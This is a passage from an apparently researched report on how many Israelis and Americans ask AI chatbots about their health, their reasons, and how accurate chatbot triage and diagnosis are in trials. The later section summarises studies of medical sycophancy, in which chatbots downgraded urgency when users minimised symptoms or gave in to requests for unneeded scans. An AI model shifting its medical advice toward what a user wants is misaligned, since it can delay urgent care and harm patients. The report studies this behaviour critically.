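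These figures imply that the average person who asks in a given week does so on about 1.4 days. One quarter of 800 million is 200 million people a week, and 40 million a day adds up to 280 million over seven days (280 ÷ 200 = 1.4).

OpenAI also found in its records that seven in ten health conversations in the United States take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. That is only somewhat higher than the share of waking time that falls outside clinic hours, which is about 60% if clinics open only on weekdays and a person sleeps eight hours a night. Clinics would then be open for 45 of that person's 112 waking hours a week.

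Surveys can measure the share of a whole population that uses AI for health, whereas OpenAI's records leave out everyone who uses Gemini or no chatbot at all. The records also don't reliably distinguish patients from nursing students, and OpenAI's definition of healthcare includes insurance claims and medical bills. The report gives no figure for Israel, but the share of Israelis who use ChatGPT in a typical week must be between 31% (the daily users in CTech's report) and 88% (everyone who uses it). If a quarter of those weekly users ask about health, that is roughly 8% to 22% of the public each week, which is consistent with either Maccabi's 32% or Assuta's 54%.

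OpenAI has an obvious interest in reporting high use. The same report asks US regulators for a clearer path to approve AI medical devices for consumers, and OpenAI unveiled ChatGPT Health within days of publishing it. The report's claim that three in five US adults had used AI for their health in the past three months also looks wrong as stated, since KFF found about half that share over a full year. *OpenAI suggests ChatGPT play doctor* (Bove, 2026) repeated the figure as a share of Americans, but *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (Axios, 2026) describes OpenAI's survey as one of ChatGPT users. That would resolve the conflict, since about two thirds of the chatbot users in Pew's survey use chatbots for health (34 ÷ 51).

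Independent researchers have partly checked OpenAI's 5% figure for messages. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in four countries to donate their complete histories. Health made up 5.4% of conversations in Pakistan, 6.7% in Nigeria, 7.1% in India and 11.6% in Brazil. The donors were volunteers from an online work platform, and a conversation is a larger unit than a message, but the results make OpenAI's figure believable.

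The donated histories also show that many health questions are not attempts to assess one's own condition. Only 46% to 64% of the health conversations, depending on the country, concerned the user's own health. Questions about symptoms made up 15% to 18%, and general health information was the largest category in every country. OpenAI's figure of one in four therefore includes many people who were not asking what was wrong with them.

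### Is Israel unusual?

Israelis seem to use AI more than Americans or Germans. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates general AI use from activity on Microsoft's products, adjusted for differences between countries. In the second half of 2025, 36.1% of Israelis aged 15 to 64 used generative AI, compared with 28.6% of Germans and 28.3% of Americans. Israel ranked 12th in the world, and 13th in early 2026. Microsoft's percentages are probably too low, since its American figure for early 2026 is 31.3% and Pew found that 51% of adults use chatbots. The ratios between countries are more useful. Israeli use was about 27% higher than German or American use.

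If we assume that health use rises in proportion to general use, we can use those ratios to estimate how Israelis would have answered the foreign surveys' questions. In autumn 2025, 45% of Germans and about 41% of Americans asked chatbots about health at least rarely. Multiplying by the ratios gives 57% and 52% for Israel, on either side of Assuta's 54%. If "sometimes" in Assuta's survey meant any use at all, Assuta's figure is about what we would expect from a country that uses a lot of AI.

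If Assuta instead offered a scale and counted only people who answered "sometimes" or more, the comparable figures are 27% for Germany and 22% for the United States, or 34% and 28% after the same adjustment. Israel's 54% would then be exceptional. Nothing else known about Israeli AI use suggests a lead that large, and Maccabi's 32% counts against it.

The 54% is therefore high mainly because the question was broad or because the figure is a share of AI users only, though Israel does have a moderate lead. That lead could be somewhat larger in health than in general use, because Bitkom and Pew asked about health topics of every kind, while Assuta asked only about people's own medical condition.

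## Why do people ask AI about their health, and what do they do next?

Americans who ask AI about their health mostly want quick answers and more information, and they tend to use it alongside medical care. About one in seven say AI's advice led them to skip a medical visit they would otherwise have made. These findings come from a survey by Gallup and West Health, a group of non-profits that works to lower healthcare costs. The published Israeli results don't give people's reasons for asking AI, but other data suggest that waiting times for care are a likelier reason in Israel than cost.

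### How many Americans use AI for health

West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports on a Gallup survey of 5,660 adults, conducted between October 27 and December 22, 2025. All belonged to Gallup's standing panel, which it recruits using random phone numbers and addresses. People without regular internet access received a paper questionnaire, so the survey included them, unlike most online polls. The margin of error is at most 2.1 percentage points, the same as for a purely random sample of about 2,200 people. It is larger than the sample size would suggest, presumably because of weighting.

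One in four US adults, or about 66 million people, had used AI for health in the past 30 days. About 70% of adults had used AI for any purpose, Raynes and Maese report in Gallup's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*.

West Health gives most of the survey's other percentages as shares of people who had used AI for health in that period ("recent users"), but this group appears to be about 40% of adults, not 25%. This estimate comes from comparing West Health's figures for the topics people asked about, which are shares of recent users, with those on West Health-Gallup's results page *Have ever used AI to gather health-related information about*, which are shares of all respondents.

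| Topic in the past 30 days | Share of recent users | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition or exercise | 59% | 24% |
| Physical symptoms | 58% | 23% |
| Medication side effects | 46% | 18% |
| Interpreting medical information, such as test results | 44% | 18% |
| A diagnosis or medical condition | 38% | 15% |
| Mental health or emotional concerns | 24% | 10% |
| Preparing for a doctor's visit | Not given | 9% |

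The second column divided by the first is about 0.4 in every row with both figures, so recent users must be about 40% of respondents. Two other figures are close to this estimate. West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* reports that 2,407 people, or 43% of the sample, answered a question for recent users about skipped visits. West Health also equates 14% of recent users with 14 million people, which implies 100 million recent users, or 38% of adults.

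The figures probably differ because 25% said yes to one general question, while about 40% said yes to at least one topic on a list. Someone who asked ChatGPT for a high-protein dinner may not think of that as health advice until a list mentions nutrition. Unlike Maccabi's list of sources, a list of topics tends to raise the figure because each topic can remind people of something they asked.

The West Health-Gallup survey also defined AI broadly, with answer options that included fitness apps and wearable devices with AI features. Raynes and Maese report that 61% of recent users had used a general chatbot such as ChatGPT and 55% had used AI built into a web search, so up to 39% may not have used a general chatbot for health.

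### The reasons people gave

Gallup asked recent users whether they had turned to AI for each of twelve reasons.

| Reason | Share of recent users |
|---|---|
| Wanted answers quickly | 71% |
| Wanted additional information | 71% |
| Curious about what AI would say | 67% |
| Prefer own research before seeing a doctor | 59% |
| Prefer own research after seeing a doctor | 56% |
| Wanted help outside business hours | 42% |
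| Didn't want to pay for a visit | 27% |
| No time to make an appointment | 21% |
| Felt dismissed or ignored by a provider in the past | 21% |
| Too embarrassed to talk to a person | 18% |
| Couldn't access a doctor or provider | 16% |
| Unable to pay for a visit | 14% |

West Health-Gallup's *Reasons for using AI for health-related information (last 30 days)* gives figures up to three points higher, probably because it leaves out people who skipped a question.

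The shares agreeing with each reason add up to 483%, so the average recent user agreed with almost five. The survey therefore doesn't show which reason was decisive for anyone. A person who asks ChatGPT about everything might truthfully agree that they wanted to avoid a doctor's fee, even though they would still have asked if seeing a doctor were free.

People's reasons for using AI varied with income and age. Among adults in households earning less than $24,000 a year, 32% said they had used AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. Among recent users, 69% of those aged 18 to 29 wanted to do their own research before seeing a doctor, compared with 43% of those aged 65 and over.

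In the survey, 42% wanted help outside business hours, a smaller share than might be expected from OpenAI's finding that seven in ten health conversations take place outside clinic hours. The survey counts people and OpenAI counts conversations, but many people who ask in the evening may also do so because they have time then, rather than because clinics are closed.

*Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance*, an Associated Press report (Swenson and Sanders, 2026), describes an assistant principal in Alabama who sometimes works up to 70 hours a week. She used AI to understand her lab results after seeing an endocrinologist (a hormone specialist). She also regularly asks chatbots whether she should take time off for an appointment about an ailment or just monitor it. Her reasons include lack of time and wanting more information.

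### What users say AI did for them

Among recent users, who had all used AI in the past month, 46% said AI had made them feel more confident talking with a provider or asking questions, 22% said it had helped them catch a health problem earlier, and 19% said it had helped them avoid an unnecessary test or procedure. If recent users are 40% of adults, these are about 18%, 9% and 8% of all adults. The questions began "Has an AI tool or chatbot ever", according to West Health-Gallup's *Outcomes of using AI for healthcare information*, so the benefits could date from before then.

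People can judge their own confidence fairly well, but they can't easily judge whether AI led to earlier detection of a disease or spared them an unnecessary test. To know that AI helped catch a disease earlier, a patient would have to know when a doctor would otherwise have found it. A patient who avoided a test usually can't tell whether it was unnecessary, because there is no result to check. Someone whom a chatbot wrongly talked out of a useful scan could sincerely count it as an unnecessary test avoided. Many respondents recognized the difficulty, with 19% unsure about earlier detection and 17% unsure about avoided tests.

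The reports of harm have the same problem. Eleven percent said AI had given them advice they thought was unsafe, and 20% were not sure. The true share could be higher, because people can report only the unsafe advice they recognized, or lower, if some of them mistook sound advice for dangerous advice. To establish benefit or harm, researchers would need to follow similar patients who do and don't use AI and compare their outcomes.

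### Before, after or instead of a visit

Researching before a visit is the most common of the three patterns, at 59% of recent users, or about 24% of adults. But only 9% of adults had used AI in the past month specifically to prepare for a doctor's visit. Much of the research "before seeing a doctor" may happen before people have decided whether to go, which fits KFF's finding that 16% of adults had used AI to help with that decision. Pronova BKK reports a similar figure for Germany, almost half of respondents, but it is an insurer that pays for doctor's visits and so has an interest in how often people make them.

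Research after a visit is almost as common, at 56% of recent users, or about 22% of adults. The 18% of adults who asked AI to interpret test results, doctors' notes or similar information are probably a large part of this group. At least 15% of recent users are in both groups, because 59% and 56% add up to 115%.

Using AI instead of seeing a provider is much less common. In a Gallup survey, 14% of recent users said that, in the past 30 days, information or advice from AI had led them not to see a provider they otherwise would have seen. Allowing for weighting, the margin of error is about two points, so the true share is probably between 12% and 16%. These users make up five or six of every hundred adults, which is a large number for a single month.

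West Health adds that 84% of recent users "still saw a healthcare provider", but this is probably a misreading of the same question. The question allowed only yes or no, and 84% and 14% add up to 98%, with the other 2% not answering. The 84% would then be the people who said no, including anyone who had no reason to see a doctor that month. It would also be surprising if five in six recent users had seen a provider within 30 days.

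Some people use AI when they would not have seen a doctor anyway. Of recent users, 27% gave not wanting to pay for a visit as a reason, but only 14% had skipped a visit because of AI. So at least 13% of recent users wanted to avoid the cost but did not skip a visit because of AI. Some of them may have paid for a visit in the end. Others would have stayed home even without AI, so for them the fair comparison is between AI's advice and no advice.

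EY, which sells AI services, found that 26% of respondents had used AI to get quick health information without seeing a doctor. This is a poor measure of how often AI replaces care, because it covers six months and may include people who would not have seen a doctor anyway.

A skipped visit may do no harm. If a chatbot correctly explains that a cold will pass, the patient avoids an unnecessary trip and the doctor has time for someone else. Gallup did not ask what illness people had or how it turned out. It also did not measure delay, so someone who waited a week because a chatbot reassured them and then saw a doctor could have answered either yes or no.

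People evidently don't need to trust AI strongly to act on its advice. Only 4% of recent users strongly trusted the accuracy of AI health information, so at least 10% of them skipped a visit without trusting it that much. Whether they skip a visit may depend more on how much trouble it would be.

### Which reasons apply in Israel

Cost should matter less in Israel than in the United States because every Israeli resident is insured, but care is not free. Hadar (2026) reports in *Public, but Not Free*, a Hebrew article for Ynet, that households directly paid almost a fifth of the 157.2 billion shekels Israel spent on health in 2025.

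More Israelis go without care because of waiting than because of cost. In a 2024 survey of 2,558 adults by the Myers-JDC-Brookdale Institute, 32% had skipped treatment because of long waits, 19% because of obstacles such as distance and 12% because of cost, according to The Jerusalem Post. The 12% includes people who went without medicines or other care as well as those who skipped consultations, so the share who could not afford to see a doctor was probably lower.

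The longest waits are for specialists. The Central Bureau of Statistics published its 2025 social survey of Israelis aged 20 and over in July 2026. Among respondents who had seen a specialist, 37% got an appointment within two weeks, about 33% waited more than a month and almost 10% waited more than three months, according to the Russian-language news site IsraelInfo. The *State of the Nation Report 2025* (2025), from the Taub Center, an Israeli social policy research institute, reports waits of around 50 days in neurology and endocrinology. The bureau's figures leave out people who gave up before getting an appointment, so they understate the problem.

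In the Brookdale survey, 41% of Maccabi members had waited over a month for a specialist, the highest share among the four health funds. The share was 34% at Clalit, 32% at Leumit and 27% at Meuhedet.

Family doctors are easier to see, but access seems to be getting worse. In the Brookdale survey, 22% of Israelis had waited more than five days to see one, with rates of 30% in Tel Aviv and 12% in Haifa. In *How Waits for Family Doctors Grew Longer*, Hadar (2026) describes waits of up to two weeks by July 2026. Hadar attributes the strain to an aging population, a shortage of family medicine specialists and a surge in digital requests from patients. Almost half of those specialists are close to retirement.

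People who want same-day help can go to an urgent care center or an emergency room. Hadar (2026), in *One million Israelis waited over a month for specialist care, survey shows*, reports that 22% of adults visited an emergency room in 2025 and that the wait bothered 61% of them. Seven percent of people had no urgent medical service in their area, but the share was 28% in the northern district and 29% among Israelis in the West Bank. Private care, which 19% of adults used during the year, is another way to be seen sooner. A chatbot answers quickly and costs little or nothing, but it cannot examine anyone or order a scan.

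Feeling dismissed by a family doctor is probably a less common reason in Israel. IsraelInfo specifies that the 96% satisfaction with family doctors refers to their attitude toward patients, so it doesn't conflict with complaints about waiting. Israelis also trust the health system more than any other institution, with 87% expressing trust, according to Israel National News. Satisfaction is lower in emergency rooms, where 20% of visitors rated their care negatively.

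Some Israelis turn to AI when doctors seem to have missed something. *The Doctor Refused to Check What ChatGPT Suggested* (Hadar, 2026) describes a 37-year-old CrossFit athlete with severe rib pain. Doctors at an urgent care center, his health fund and the emergency room of Ichilov hospital in Tel Aviv all thought the problem was muscular. ChatGPT kept suggesting that doctors rule out a blood clot in the lung, and doctors at Rambam hospital in Haifa eventually found one. In this case, AI's advice supported seeking more care. Newspapers rarely report on people who receive the same warning and turn out to have a strained muscle, so the story cannot show how often such persistence uncovers a serious problem.

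No source directly links Israeli waiting times to AI use, and none of the surveys reported on both. The Brookdale results suggest that waiting cannot be the main cause of the recent growth in AI use, because the share of Israelis who skipped treatment over waits was similar in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Long waits may still influence who turns to a chatbot now. A pollster could test this by asking the same people about their waits and their AI use, and comparing those of similar age and health.

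Israelis also have plenty of medical information to ask about. In the Brookdale survey, 64% of respondents had viewed their medical records online. A patient who can read blood test results at home before speaking to the doctor may well paste them into a chatbot, even if the next appointment is only two days away.

### One patient's decision about surgery

*ChatGPT Was on My Medical Team*, an October 2026 Israel Democracy Institute essay by the researcher Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler, describes her use of AI after medical consultations. She had to decide quickly whether to have her ovaries removed. It was not clear that anything was wrong with them, and her latest ultrasound looked slightly less worrying than the previous one. A leading gynecologist recommended surgery, and so did Shwartz Altshuler's sister, a senior physician in another field.

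The night after speaking to them, she gave ChatGPT her test results. It analyzed the ultrasound printouts, set out arguments and probabilities, and repeated its explanations in simpler terms. It answered one question five times without a sign of impatience. ChatGPT's assessment differed from her sister's, which left her feeling lost, and the next morning she consulted her longtime family doctor. Then she decided to have the operation.

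The clearest change was therefore an additional conversation with a doctor. ChatGPT had given her a reason to doubt the first two opinions, and she discussed that doubt with someone who had known her for years. West Health's release gives a figure for visits that AI replaced but not for visits it prompted, so it cannot show whether AI reduces or increases overall demand for doctors.

Shwartz Altshuler describes making her decision in a "marketplace of trust", where she gave each adviser a different weight based on expertise, familiarity, past experience, closeness, availability and possible interests. ChatGPT was clearly more available than the others, since it could go over the same scan all night. A worried patient may find it hard to separate that availability from accuracy, although it doesn't make ChatGPT's reading of the scan any more likely to be correct.

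It is unclear from the essay whether ChatGPT's assessment was right, or whether she would have chosen differently without it, even though her final choice matched the doctors' advice. Her circumstances were also unusual. She has studied how people rely on technology for years, has a senior physician in the family, and could consult her family doctor the next morning, while more than a fifth of Israelis wait over five days to see one.

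## How accurate are AI assessments when patients rely on them?

AI chatbots are usually accurate when they receive a complete written description of an illness, and much less accurate when members of the public have to describe the problem and interpret the reply. In a large randomized trial at Oxford, three language models from 2024 named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when working alone, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 35%. Researchers do not appear to have published a similar trial of models from the second half of 2026, so the accuracy of the newest chatbots when patients use them is largely unknown.

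### Three ways to test medical AI

In the most common kind of test, a model reads a case written by doctors and answers a question about it. The case contains the important facts in clear language, often with measurements such as blood pressure, so the result shows how well the model does with good information. In one such test at the American hospital group Mass General Brigham, reported by the science news site Technology Networks, Grok 4 and GPT-5 scored highest for clinical reasoning, at 78%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored lowest, at 64%. Newer models generally did better than older ones.

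Other researchers give the AI a real patient's medical record, which includes drug allergies and earlier illnesses that the patient may forget to mention. Clinics can run such systems, but a chatbot used at home normally has only what the person types or uploads.

In the trials closest to Assuta's question, members of the public describe symptoms to a chatbot, then decide what might be wrong and what to do. These trials measure how well the person and the chatbot perform together. Few such trials exist, probably because each one needs hundreds of volunteers.

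### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 British adults between August and October 2024. Three doctors had written ten scenarios about everyday situations, with causes ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. For each scenario, they agreed on the right course of action from five options, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that a sensible answer might mention.

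The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted website such as Britain's National Health Service site. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

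| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which means it named one in at most about 48% of its answers. There was no statistically significant difference between the groups on the course of action, and all of them tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

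Almost all of the lost accuracy in the table's first column comes from the exchange between person and chatbot, because the models rarely failed to name a relevant condition when they had the whole scenario. In the second column, the models chose wrongly in about 44% of cases, which perfect communication would not have corrected.

The trial has limits that could push the results either way. Participants were imagining an illness, so they could not check their own bodies for further symptoms when the chatbot asked. They were also calm, unlike a person with severe chest pain. The models are also old. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*, reports that GPT-5.5 Instant had become the default model for free users by June 2026, about 20 months after the Oxford researchers finished collecting data. In OpenAI's own health tests, it matched the company's best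 models of the time. Newer models should choose the right course of action more often than GPT-4o did. It is less clear that they would help people name the right condition, because the Oxford participants were not held back by a lack of medical knowledge.

### Where an exchange can fail

A conversation can go wrong at the first message if the patient leaves out something important. Bean and colleagues reviewed 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in seven of those 16. Patients often don't know which details matter. Someone with a bad headache may not think to mention that it came on within seconds, even though that is one of the main signs of bleeding around the brain.

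Patients may also ask the wrong question. Several participants asked closed questions, such as whether their symptoms could be related to stress. A chatbot can correctly answer yes without mentioning a dangerous alternative cause.

A good doctor asks for more details when a patient's question is vague or narrow, but chatbots often answer right away. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how chatbots direct patients to care, includes a reply to a dizzy user that combined self-care tips, emergency warnings and follow-up questions. The right next step was to ask one specific question, but the reply put its questions at the end, where a dizzy person could easily miss them.

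The model can also make mistakes. One conversation in the Oxford study went wrong because the model gave too much weight to the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. Two participants described a suspected brain bleed in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

A reply that includes the correct condition helps only if the patient picks it out. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Choosing at random from the chatbots' suggestions would have given about 34%, so the participants' judgment added very little.

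These figures allow a rough estimate of where the loss occurred. Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when the models had the full scenario, a loss of 26 points. Fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers included a relevant condition, a further loss of at least 34 points. More was lost between the chatbot's reply and the participant's conclusion than between the symptoms and the reply. Better questions from the chatbot could therefore recover less than half of the total loss, unless they also led to shorter and clearer replies.

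Finally, a model may shift toward what the user believes at the expense of medical accuracy, which *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) calls medical sycophancy. This can make its advice more urgent or less urgent. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes chatbots that lowered the urgency of their advice when simulated users played their symptoms down, for example by saying that bleeding had basically stopped or that a trip to hospital would be a waste. This happened with chatbots running on ChatGPT, Claude and the medical model MedGemma, and written instructions did not fully prevent it. Customer ratings are unlikely to reveal the problem, because a user who wants reassurance will probably rate a reassuring reply highly.

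*SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested AI models with simulated emergency patients who pressed for care they did not need. The models gave in to requests for scans 16.8 percentage points more often than to requests where the harm would be more immediate. This may be because the harm from an unnecessary scan, such as radiation or a worrying chance finding, is uncertain and comes later.

Both of these experiments used language models to play the patients, and the Oxford trial suggests caution about that method. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients' results also did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. Simulations can show that a model sometimes gives in, but they do not reliably show how often it does so with real patients.

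### When the chatbot interviews the patient

A much larger study by Google suggests that chatbots can get many of the missing details by asking for them. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif et al., 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 people to five versions of a chatbot in the Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026. Unlike the Oxford participants, these people described their own symptoms. One version, running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked for more information first. Two of them used the questions that doctors learn in training, such as when the problem began and what makes it worse, and two chose their own questions.

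The chatbot versions that interviewed the user were on average about 28% more accurate than the version that let the user lead. The correct diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five suggestions in 78% of cases when it asked standard medical questions and 72% when it asked its own, a difference that could be due to chance. Older online symptom checkers, which match symptoms to a list of diseases, reached only 20% to 40% in earlier studies that Breda and colleagues cite.

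Clinicians read the transcripts of 517 of the conversations and wrote their own lists of possible diagnoses. The chatbot's lists contained the right diagnosis more often. This doesn't show that the chatbot would beat a doctor in a consultation, because the clinicians could not ask their own questions or examine anyone. The result can reverse when doctors ask the questions. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), residents (doctors training in a specialty) and language models interviewed the same simulated patient about 60 deliberately difficult cases. The residents reached the right diagnosis in 48% of cases and the models in 27%, and the residents needed about 40% fewer exchanges. Most people in the Fitbit study, however, had everyday illnesses.

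The Google study's accuracy figures also record only whether the right diagnosis was on the chatbot's list of five, not whether the user recognized it or responded sensibly. In the Oxford trial, more than half of the loss occurred at that last step. The Google researchers could check accuracy only for the 1,228 people who reported a diagnosis from a clinician, about 9% of the total. People who stayed at home, perhaps because the chatbot had reassured them, are mostly missing from that group.

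Google has also tested a chatbot on patients before they saw a doctor. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, 98 patients at a Boston clinic talked to it up to five days before their appointments, and its suggestions matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases. Doctors watched every conversation live. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) adds that they never had to stop one for safety reasons, but stepped in to correct or supplement up to six. The study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it.

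Zero stops in 98 conversations is encouraging but doesn't rule out rare dangers. When an event has not occurred in n attempts, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence, which here is 3/98, or about 3%. If a chatbot gave dangerous advice at that rate to patients at home, a million conversations would include 30,000 such cases, with no doctor watching.

There is some evidence that software designed to assess symptoms can help patients make better decisions as well as inform them. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Cheng, 2026) summarizes a study by Cotte and colleagues in which patients who used a dedicated AI symptom checker became less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. Such tools lead users through an assessment, so the finding may not apply to someone who types a question into ChatGPT.

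### How well chatbots judge urgency

For a patient at home, the most important judgment is often triage, meaning how urgently they need care and where. Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-triage means recommending more, which is usually safer but wastes time and money.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for consumers' health questions, in January 2026. The following month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York published an independent test, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 60 short cases and submitted each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and sex, which produced 960 responses. For each version, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency. Half of the cases had a single correct level.

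| Correct level | Cases | Correct responses | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 35.2% | 64.8% too urgent |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93.0% | 7.0% wrong |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 76.9% | 23.1% wrong |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 48.4% | 51.6% not urgent enough |

The last row attracted the most attention, but it rests on very few cases. The four emergency cases cover only two illnesses, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each with and without test results. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate check on stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the main artery, ChatGPT Health did not under-triage in any of 128 responses. Pooling both sets lowers the error rate from 52% to 17% (33 ÷ 192). Neither rate is a good estimate for emergencies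 in general, because both depend on which illnesses the researchers chose. The pattern of errors is more informative than either rate. ChatGPT Health recognized textbook emergencies but missed ones where the danger lay in how the illness was likely to develop.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested the effect of adding that family or friends had played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Of the 40 changes with and without the remark, 21 were toward less urgent care. Nearly all of the recommendations that changed after the remark were still medically acceptable. More worryingly, a banner offering crisis help appeared in only 4 of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts, and less reliably for some patients at greater risk.

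Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues at Macquarie University in Sydney have challenged the headline figure in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). They argue that patients don't use chatbots the way the test required. The Mount Sinai prompts told the model to answer with a letter from A to D, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. The Macquarie group gave the same 60 cases to six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and varied the format.

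With the original prompts, the newer models under-triaged the four emergency cases 17% of the time. The rate rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, but it was 21% when the models had to answer the patient-style messages with a letter. All the errors in the free answers were advice to see a doctor the same day, which the four-level scale counts as too slow. Many free answers also told the patient to go to the emergency department if some further sign was present, so the 50% rate is weaker support for the Mount Sinai result than it seems.

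The Macquarie results show that the 52% is an unstable measure of how often chatbots miss emergencies. But the group did not test ChatGPT Health itself, and an asthma patient whose inhaler has stopped working may not be able to wait until the end of the day, so the results don't establish that chatbots are safe. In Israel, same-day appointments with a family doctor can be hard to get, so "see a doctor today" will often mean going to an urgent care center or emergency room, and a chatbot may not make that clear.

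The most recent test of this kind, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, published in November, compares three models from 2026 on questions a patient might ask about breathing problems. In high-risk cases, GPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 responses (8%), Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 (16%) and Grok 4.1 in 11 (22%). A patient's risk therefore depends considerably on which chatbot they use, although the exact rates are uncertain with only 50 responses per model. The questions came from researchers, so the results are weak evidence of how the models respond when a breathless person types the message.

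Some models instead err on the side of caution. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 recognized all 28 psychiatric emergencies but rated many milder cases as more urgent than they were. Their overall accuracy was 42% and 46%, respectively. A developer can reduce missed emergencies by making a model more cautious, but this also causes more false alarms.

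### Do chatbots recommend unnecessary tests?

An Israeli study found that language models usually avoid recommending tests a patient doesn't need. Researchers from the health fund Clalit and Ben-Gurion University of the Negev published it in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026. *Language Models Only Rarely Recommend Unnecessary Tests* (Blizovsky, 2026), a Hebrew article on the science site Hayadan, describes the design. The team turned 15 recommendations from Choosing Wisely, an international campaign against tests and treatments that rarely help, into 225 written scenarios. Some described a patient who needed no test or treatment, and matching scenarios added a detail that justified one. Without the matching scenarios, a model that always advised against tests would have scored perfectly.

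*Asking the Chatbot Whether to Get Tested?* (Gueta, 2026), a Hebrew article for Ynet, reports that six commercial models recommended something unnecessary in 5.4% of the cases where they should have advised against it, and wrongly advised against something necessary in 0.6% of the others. The errors were concentrated in cases where doctors themselves disagree. *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* (Swan, 2026) reports that the models recommended unnecessary electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) for low-risk patients in 28.3% of responses, and unnecessary ultrasounds for small thyroid lumps found by chance in 42.8%.

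Those two topics may account for most of the errors. If all 15 topics had equal weight, electrocardiograms and thyroid ultrasounds would contribute 4.7 of the 5.4 percentage points ((28.3 + 42.8) ÷ 15), and the average for the other 13 would be under 1%. A patient who asks about one of the disputed topics is therefore much more likely to get unnecessary advice than the overall rate implies. Guy Laban of Ben-Gurion University told Swan that the rate of unnecessary recommendations also varied by model, from below 10% to 80% on identical cases.

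Real patients may get less restrained advice because many of them want the test, and the study did not examine what happens when a patient insists. Dean Ariel, a Clalit family doctor who co-led the study, told Gueta that models have become much better at keeping to their advice when they detect danger, but that users can eventually get them to change it.

A study with a different design, *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Cheng, 2026), gave a less favorable result. Across 200 cases, the tests and referrals that language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended. This doesn't prove waste, since the physicians may have ordered too little. This result and the Israeli one can both be true. Each Israeli scenario concerned a specific decision, and models were probably trained on Choosing Wisely's advice,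 which is widely published. A model asked an open question about what to do next can list every test that might conceivably help. Patients rarely ask about a single Choosing Wisely recommendation, and "what tests should I have?" is closer to the open question.

### A dedicated system at a virtual clinic

The most favorable comparison of AI with doctors comes from a system that patients cannot open on their phones like ChatGPT. Dan Zeltzer, a health economist at Tel Aviv University, led a 2025 study of Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual urgent care clinic in Los Angeles that works with the Israeli startup K Health. The Jerusalem Post reports that the study covered 461 adult visits in June and July 2024. Reviewers rated the AI's recommendations better than the physician's in 21% of cases, the physician's better in 11%, and the two equal in 68%. Ynetnews' *AI beats doctors in accuracy of diagnoses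 and treatment, study finds* presents this as a victory for AI, which is fair for the cases where the two differed, because the AI was rated better in about two thirds of them (21 ÷ 32).

These figures don't measure what happens when someone consults a general chatbot at home. K Health's software questions the patient in a set order and combines the answers with the medical record, including chronic illnesses, medicines and allergies, which removes much of the risk that the patient will leave something out. The visits also involved a limited range of fairly common complaints, such as respiratory, urinary and dental symptoms. Most importantly, the recommendations went to a physician, who decided what to tell the patient. The patient never had to choose between several suggestions, which the Oxford participants did badly.

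The clinic's software showed physicians the AI's recommendations before they made their own decisions, so the two sets of recommendations being compared were not independent. Some physicians may have adopted a good suggestion from the AI, which would raise the number of ties.

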